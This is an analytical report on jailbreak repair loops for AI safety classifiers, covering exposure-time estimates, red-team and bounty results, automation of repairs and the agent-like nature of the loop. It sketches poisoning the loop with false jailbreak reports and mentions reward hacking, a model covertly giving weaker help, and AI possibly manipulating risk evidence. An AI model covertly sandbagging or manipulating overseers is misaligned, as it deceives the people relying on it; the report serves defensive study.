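If repair times vary, *T* is their average, and a few slow repairs can raise it a lot. Suppose a developer fixes nine jailbreaks in a day each and the tenth in 60 days. The average is 6.9 days, so with one new jailbreak a month, attackers have a working jailbreak about 21% of the time. Reporting only the typical repair time of one day would make users seem much safer than they are.

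In May 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards would be available at most 10% to 20% of the time. If each took five days to fix, the estimate would allow for a new one every three to seven weeks. Anthropic presented the estimate as a judgement and did not say how often new jailbreaks appear or how long they take to fix on average. It does not appear to have published how often such jailbreaks were actually available.

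One day in ten adds up to more than a month each year. Anthropic considered this acceptable partly because each repair would interrupt a weapon maker who still needed more answers. But it acknowledged that someone might quickly get a useful plan from the model and then spend months carrying it out without further help.

Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse, and Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this. When they applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This loss of quality may be disappearing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research which found that it vanishes as models become more capable.

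The formula also assumes that each repair holds. If attackers publish working variants the day after a repair, the exposure continues until the developer blocks those too.

The calculation leaves out secret jailbreaks. The developer can't count them, and it can't start fixing one until a report or a monitor reveals the technique. Suppose criminals find an average of one secret jailbreak a year, at random times, and each works for six months. Somebody would then have a working secret jailbreak about 39% of the time, even if the developer fixed every public one within hours. Far fewer people can use a secret jailbreak than a public one, but they may be more skilled and more determined. Faster retraining doesn't help the developer discover secret jailbreaks sooner, so it gains more from better monitoring.

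### How fast does a repair need to be?

How quickly a developer needs to fix a jailbreak depends on how long an attacker needs to do serious damage. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated limit. The developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data for its model and classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. If continuous testing suggests that the risk will pass the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, if that fails, to restrict access.

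Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a cost in time. Suppose a plan needs 60 answers and a novice can make use of two a day. Without safeguards, the plan takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days of work, it takes 70, and anyone unwilling to spend that long gives up. The expected damage in a year is:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long different attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce the total damage because attackers need more time to reach the same chance of success. A universal jailbreak that anyone can use removes most of that extra time at once.

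The researchers simulated such a collapse. Novices started their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. The risk rose gradually because each attempt still took time, and it passed the limit after three months. A one-month repair was therefore fast enough. That month begins only when the developer identifies the problem, so in this example the developer has about two months to notice it.

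A real developer can't adopt these numbers as they are. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from example values they consider highly uncertain. They also assume that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. That seems optimistic for a widely publicised jailbreak, which might encourage people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

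The argument fails when harm comes quickly. Clymer and colleagues write that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time, and they leave the problem open. Some cyberattacks are this fast. An attacker may be able to use a working exploit the same day they obtain it, so even the one-business-day fix that OpenAI reported could be too slow.

Their plan for testing safeguards would also help show whether repairs hold. Testers would attack a system that the developer updates every 24 hours, or sooner if the testers obtain three harmful answers. Besides measuring how hard it is to find a jailbreak, as a test on an unchanging system does, this can also measure how long the jailbreak keeps working and how much effort the next one takes.

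### Have safeguards become harder to break?

If fixes hold, each new version of a safeguard should take more effort to break, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this has happened. In its early 2025 public challenge, even the four people who answered all eight questions had to keep adapting their techniques. After answering seven, each of them needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth, according to Anthropic.

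Cunningham and colleagues later compared four versions of the classifiers. They counted a vulnerability as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, and a jailbreak as universal if it worked on all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
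| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by almost three-quarters from the first version to the last, but the last version's rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the last version had been as easy to break as the first, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer versions together. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on those versions, compared with the 19 that the first version's rate would predict.

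The conditions also changed between tests. The classifiers protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards when it tested the two-stage system. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak of that system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A universal jailbreak may therefore still exist for the version with a probe, even though testers found none in roughly 1,700 hours.

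Government testers have seen a similar improvement. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the older model in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, and needed over seven hours to break the newer one. But by December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried.

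Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. Data from a public competition showed that smarter models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, with scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The investment has also focused on a few subjects. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

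Progress may have continued despite the team's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 four months later. The jailbreak concerned hacking, where harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones, and by then the institute had its new attack method. CNAS argues that this method has made jailbreaks easier to find again. It recommends monthly meetings between US agencies and developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Davies had warned that the institute's attacks became more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

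### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tried the same attacks on models from four companies in the summer of 2026. Timm and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The attacks covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight harmful requests in each field and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on a further set of requests and then on all 72 in the field. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

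| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit for models on which the team found nothing, so the true cost could be far higher. The costs are useful for comparing the models, but they all assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker starting from nothing would have to spend more.

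The results also suggest that some repairs don't last because they block specific prompts but not the underlying methods. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have already blocked the exact prompts used in public jailbreaks, so they adapted them. The adapted versions still worked on Grok and Gemini, so any earlier repairs of those models had evidently not covered the methods behind the prompts.

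Fixing jailbreaks in one field may not help in another. The team's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Timm and colleagues think the two strongest models benefited from more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began using in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave was until recently fairly pessimistic about whether developers could build effective defences.

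However, FAR.AI used only attacks it had prepared in advance. It left out methods that learn from a model's responses, which are more expensive but work better against strong defences. That omission probably matters a great deal, because GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both withstood all 1,500 attacks even though the UK institute had found a jailbreak for each within hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safeguards between the institute's tests and FAR.AI's, so those changes may explain part of the difference.

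The automated grading missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. But the gap between the models is too large for grading errors to explain. FAR.AI isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because it has also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

### Why the results don't form a trend

These tests can't be read in date order as a history of progress, because they measure effort differently. The 1,700 hours in Anthropic's January 2026 result are the combined time of all its testers, including those who failed. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are the time one expert team needed to succeed. The same system could produce both results if most testers fail and a few specialists succeed quickly.

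The tests also define success differently. Anthropic required answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. FAR.AI required success on three-quarters of a much larger set. Such differences help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8, even though 0DIN had counted 91 techniques that worked on it.

A fairer test would have the same people attack the old and new versions, with the same requests and the same amount of time, and let them adapt their attacks to each. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) meets part of this standard. It used the same four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. The same five judge models assessed all three, and an attack counted as a success only if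 at least four judges agreed.

Some later results suggest that developers with weaker safeguards can catch up. The newer Grok 4.7 ranks third in the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a security company. But F5 didn't repeat FAR.AI's test, and its ranking also places Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, well above Fable 5.1. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether SpaceXAI has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found.

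Outside testing has also become less consistent. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic said it gave government researchers access at several stages of development and used their findings to improve its defences. The institute can still test a model after release, but by then attackers with access to the model can already exploit any weakness it finds.

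## Which steps run without people, and where do people still decide?

Software does most of the repetitive work in the update loop, including blocking requests, writing training examples, retraining classifiers and scoring the results. Developers say people write the rules, confirm how serious a jailbreak is, set thresholds, vet trusted users and deal with governments. Developers say least about releases, including whether a person must approve each retrained classifier before it reaches users.

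In the table, "stated" means the developer has publicly described the step, "inferred" means the answer follows from what it has described, and "unknown" means it doesn't appear to have published an answer.

| Step | What software does | What people decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Automated attackers search for bypasses, and monitors flag stored conversations | Which harms to look for and which outside reports to pursue | Software's part stated (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google); people's part partly inferred |
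| Judge | Graders compare a jailbroken answer with a rubric | How severe the jailbreak is, who should fix it and whether to tell officials | Stated (Anthropic, Google); partly stated (OpenAI) |
| Build | Language models write variants of the attack, and a training run uses them | What the rules say and which kind of repair to make | Software's part stated (all three); choice of repair mostly inferred |
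| Test | Software runs attacks and counts blocked harmless requests | How many false positives to accept and whether a disputed result is a real break | Stated (Anthropic); mostly inferred (OpenAI, Google) |
| Release | Servers apply the new version to later requests | Whether the new version is ready | Stated for new Anthropic models; unknown for routine classifier updates at all three |
| Watch | Live classifiers block requests, and monitors keep checking | Who gets weaker safeguards and when complaints justify loosening them | Stated (Anthropic); share of flagged conversations that people read unknown |

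### What people do at Anthropic

Live blocking has to run without people because a classifier checks each exchange while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes another automatic step. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the model's system prompt to steer its answer. This happens mid-conversation, so nobody could review it first.

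The work around the classifiers still takes many people. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It also manually vets customers before exempting them from a classifier, checking whether each organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its information.

Working with government testers also takes staff time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the testers direct access to classifier scores so that they could refine their attacks. Anthropic's staff were in daily contact with them during critical phases.

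The clearest formal duty belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who under the company's May 2025 plan must investigate and act within 30 days when a material change weakens the case for the safeguards. The deadline applies to that overall case, so Anthropic could fix an individual jailbreak much sooner.

It isn't clear whether the 30-day deadline still applies. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer's listed duties include approving relevant deployment decisions and making judgement calls about how to apply the policy, but the list doesn't include the deadline. It also doesn't specify whether releasing a retrained classifier counts as a deployment decision. If it doesn't count, someone more junior may approve routine updates, or software may release any version that passes its tests.

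### How Google and OpenAI compare

Google has described its whole process for handling one kind of attack, hidden instructions that can hijack Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace apps. According to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google learns of new attacks from human testers, automated attackers, paid outside researchers and public posts. Its trust, security and safety teams reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone.

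Software handles much of the next stage. A tool called Simula generates variants of the attack, which engineers split into training and test sets. Google then measures how much the updated defence helps by simulating attacks on several apps with and without it. Gavish describes the retraining setup as a foundation for "future extensions towards fully automated model refresh", which implies that retraining still involves people.

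In urgent cases, Google staff can reconfigure simple rules, such as which web addresses the assistant may open or when it must ask the user for confirmation. They can also block a particular pattern of text. These changes take effect sooner than a retrained model, though a block on particular wording is easier to get around.

This process doesn't necessarily cover jailbreaks. Google pays researchers for hidden-instruction attacks but excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programmes, and Gavish doesn't discuss them.

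OpenAI has published less than Google about the people involved in its updates. In its account of the Atlas browser agent, OpenAI writes that a successful new class of attack "immediately creates a concrete target" for improving the defences, and that it continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker. It mentions no check like Google's, in which named teams examine each attack before anyone trains on it. This may reflect what the companies chose to write about, since OpenAI could have a large review team that it left out, and Google's reviewers could spend a few seconds on each case.

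### AI systems that test safeguards

Anthropic has published the best evidence that software can take over skilled human work in this loop. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the collective ability of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027, but it finished in early October 2026.

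Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, describes a test that compared an automated red-teaming system with human testers. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, the company ran bounties against its biological weapons classifiers. It then gave the automated system the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 combinations. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

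This is a strong result because the best of many submissions is much harder to beat than a typical tester's. It also helps with repairs, because Anthropic could attack a new classifier for two days before release and get results that used to take months.

Anthropic hasn't yet published how it scored the attacks, how much computation the system used, or whether the system could see information that bounty participants couldn't, such as classifier scores. If it could, the system would be no less useful to Anthropic, but the result would be a poorer guide to what an outside attacker could build. Anthropic also set the test and judged the outcome itself.

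There is less evidence about AI systems that build safeguards. Language models already write most of the training examples. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production software, probably including some that trains classifiers. But none of the three companies appears to have published a trial in which an AI agent received a jailbreak report, chose a repair, built it and released it without help.

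Anthropic plans to automate more of its investigation work. By January 1, 2027, it wants a system that can investigate coordinated misuse across many users and conversations "with minimal or no human involvement". The first version will cover possible cyberattacks on some of its products. This is a considerable change from a plan it published in October 2024, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Under that plan, classifiers would be quick to retrain, but human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgement.

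### The case for removing human steps

Attackers are automating their own work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and warns that attackers who use AI can operate faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. If criminals had a system as good as Anthropic's automated red-teamer, they might find a new bypass every day or two, and a developer that needed a week to approve each repair would always be behind.

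Training is already fast enough that speeding up the other steps would save more time. Anthropic built and tested its experimental repair in under three hours. If release then takes three days, building and testing take less than 4% of the total time. Halving the release time would save a day and a half, compared with 20 minutes for halving the training time. It would also nearly halve the time attackers have to use a public jailbreak before the repair arrives.

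This argument assumes that the delay comes from waiting for people to approve the release, which Anthropic hasn't said. The company may be releasing the classifier to a few users at a time to check for faults, or waiting for technical work on its partners' clouds. Removing the approval step would do little to shorten either delay.

Human review is also hard to scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report on safeguards, it is potentially harder to exploit than other kinds of monitoring, because people may judge ambiguous cases better, but it is inherently slow. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows how much there can be to review. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges there. At one minute each, reading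 them all would take one person more than 1,100 working years.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had written. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have been put to harmless or harmful use.

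Software made this review possible, but the result depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful text. The Next Web doesn't mention staff checking a sample of the transcripts that the model hadn't flagged. Without that check, they couldn't estimate how many harmful conversations the model had missed.

The incident is also evidence against relying on people to notice faults. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logs that would have shown what was getting through, and nobody corrected it for eleven months. A simple automatic check could have found the gap on the first day by sending a request the classifiers should block and raising an alarm if it got an answer.

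### False reports and data poisoning

If a loop trains on whatever people report, an attacker can influence it by sending false reports. This is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting a system by tampering with its training data. Someone might report harmless prompts as jailbreaks so that the classifier starts to block prompts about a competitor's product or a political topic. A more ambitious attacker might try to blur the classifier's boundary between attacks and harmless prompts so that it misses real attacks.

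Generating variants would amplify the damage from a false report. All the attack examples in Peng and colleagues' training set came from six strategies, so one false report among the six could have corrupted roughly a sixth of those examples.

Software can reject the crudest fake reports by running the reported prompt and checking whether the answer is harmful. But automatic graders, including FAR.AI's, miss some real jailbreaks, so an automated process that relied on one would discard some genuine reports. Partly genuine reports are harder to detect. If an attacker used one to make the new classifier block harmless requests on a particular topic, tests on harmless requests would reveal the problem only if they included that topic.

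The risk of sabotage depends partly on who can submit reports. Anthropic accepts only approved testers into its biology bounty, which makes anonymous sabotage difficult, but anyone can report a cyber jailbreak. A saboteur can also send strange messages to the model and hope that a monitor selects them for training. None of the three companies appears to have reported an attack of this kind on its classifiers, so the danger is still hypothetical. Google has staff reproduce every finding, which is a sensible precaution, and a fully automated process would need an equally good check.

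### How blocking can increase unnoticed

A series of small, reasonable repairs can add up to a much stricter classifier. In Anthropic's 2025 test, retraining made the classifier block about a fifth more harmless biology exam questions. If five repairs in a row each had that effect, the share of these questions blocked would rise from 18% to about 45%. There is no reason to think every repair would have so large an effect, but an automatic rule that let each update raise false positives by a fifth would allow all five.

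Engineers could prevent this by comparing every new version with a fixed baseline instead of the previous version. Someone would still have to choose the baseline and notice when it no longer resembled what customers do. People also bring in complaints from outside the tests. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August 2026 after users objected. Nothing in a loop designed only to reduce successful attacks would have prompted that change.

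A developer could save time by letting software release temporary, limited restrictions immediately and having a person review them within a day, while still requiring a person's approval before any safeguard is loosened. Wrongly loosening a classifier may let out a harmful answer that nobody can take back, whereas staff can reverse a mistaken restriction after a day, though some users will have lost a day's work. Even a temporary restriction can do harm, however, if it stops a security team from fixing a flaw during an attack.

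### Systems that learn to pass their own tests

An automated loop improves whatever its tests measure, and the tests are always an imperfect measure of safety. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related problem in model training called reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the signal meant to reward good behaviour. For instance, it might write long answers because they score well, even though the extra length is useless to the reader.

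Automating the update loop is riskiest when similar AI systems write the attacks, learn to block them, and grade the result, because all three may have the same blind spots. Even a test run in good faith can mislead, as Google DeepMind found when it tried old attacks on its retrained Gemini model. An automatic release rule based on those attacks would have approved the model on results that made it look much more resistant to attack than it was.

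Anthropic expects this problem to get worse as AI takes over more research. In its policy, it warns that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may also be able to deceive the people who read that analysis. It recommends that developers in that situation seriously consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

Anthropic has also tried using a model as a reviewer. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code to check a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models. The review, which took 24 minutes, pointed out the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess Claude models and criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This suggests an AI reviewer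 can find real faults, including some that embarrass the company, but people still had to decide whether to act on them.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Testing can't detect some errors in a safeguard, because the safeguard does exactly what its designers wanted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on help with developing frontier language models. Fable 5 answered these requests but was designed to give less effective help, instead of switching to a weaker model and showing the usual notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

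Critics objected that people should know when a tool is limiting its help. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff." An automated loop could have made the hidden restriction more accurate every week without revealing that it was a bad idea.

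The same is true of decisions about scope. Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. More data can help engineers estimate how many attackers and defenders such a change would help, but people still have to decide how to weigh one group against the other, and how much risk a private company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Better technology is least likely to remove this reason, of the four, for keeping people involved.

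### Is the whole loop an agent?

As developers automate more steps, the loop starts to resemble a single system that defends itself. Whether it is a goal-directed agent or a set of separate tools affects how well people can control it. People can inspect separate tools one at a time and stop using any of them. A goal-directed agent, which pursues an objective over time and chooses how to achieve it, may do so in ways nobody expected.

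Eric Drexler gave the best-known argument that AI development doesn't require a single agent with long-term goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that even very capable AI need not be such an agent. Developing AI consists of many smaller tasks, such as gathering data, proposing designs, training and testing. Drexler proposed that separate AI services could do these tasks, each with a limited job, resources and time. Together they could improve AI very quickly, and even build new services, while people still decided what to make and how to use it.

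The automated steps in the update loop are fairly self-contained. A model writes variants of a jailbreak until it has produced enough of them, and a training program runs until it has produced a classifier. Neither step requires information about why the developer wants the result or what happens to it afterwards.

The strongest reply is that competition will push people out of the process. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report appeared. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent that acts immediately. An agent can also learn better because it can choose its own data and experiments. Developers who want the best results will therefore tend to turn their tools into agents, even if tools would be safer.

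Drexler thought human oversight didn't have to slow progress much, because research could move quickly with little supervision while people concentrated on checking the systems that would affect the world. This argument is good for much of AI research but weaker for jailbreak repairs. A new classifier protects nobody until the developer releases it, so the check Drexler would keep comes when delay does the most harm. The pressure Branwen described is therefore likely to be unusually strong for these repairs, and Anthropic's plan for investigations without people is consistent with that.

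Three tests can show how automated the safeguard update process is: whether it has a lasting objective, whether it selects its own methods, and whether it acts on the world without human approval.

OpenAI trains its automated attacker for Atlas to make the browser agent do something harmful. OpenAI chose that goal, and nothing in its account suggests that the attacker keeps a goal of its own after training. The broader aim of making Atlas safer lasts much longer, but as far as outsiders can tell, it belongs to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's classifiers are further from having an objective because they only score text. Their written rules carry over from one version to the next, but people revise them.

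A practical test is whether the software would keep finding attacks, retraining and releasing new versions if the safety staff stopped work for a month. If so, the loop would effectively have a lasting objective, even if no single part did. OpenAI writes that it trains new agents "continuously" but doesn't explain whether each round starts automatically. Anthropic hasn't disclosed this about its classifiers either.

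**Choosing the means.** OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated attackers both choose their own methods within a narrow area. OpenAI's attacker revises its attacks and has found strategies that human testers hadn't. Anthropic's red-teaming system outperformed people, so it must also choose its attacks in some way, but the company hasn't described how.

The defensive half of each loop appears to have much less autonomy than the attacking half. At Anthropic, staff seem to choose between possible repairs using the four factors in the 2025 plan. OpenAI doesn't say who or what decides which defences to change after an attack.

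Live classifiers block requests and redirect users to other models many times a day without anyone's approval, but they follow rules and thresholds that people set in advance. It matters more whether companies change the safeguards themselves without a person's approval. OpenAI's attacker practises on a simulator, so its experiments don't reach real inboxes. The retrained browser agent did reach every Atlas user, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether a person approved that release. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether a person approves its routine classifier updates.

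On the public evidence, each loop contains at least one component that behaves like an agent in a limited setting, and people seem to connect it to the rest of the loop. This is least certain for the release step. If either company lets software release a new version as soon as it passes its tests, its loop is already much closer to an agent than it appears from its documents.

Anthropic's planned investigator could also change which steps run without people. If it only writes reports for staff, it would still be a bounded service of the kind Drexler described. If it could also suspend accounts, add its findings to the training data and start a new training run, it would be choosing among several means and acting on users directly. The published goal covers only the investigation and doesn't specify what the system may do with its conclusions.
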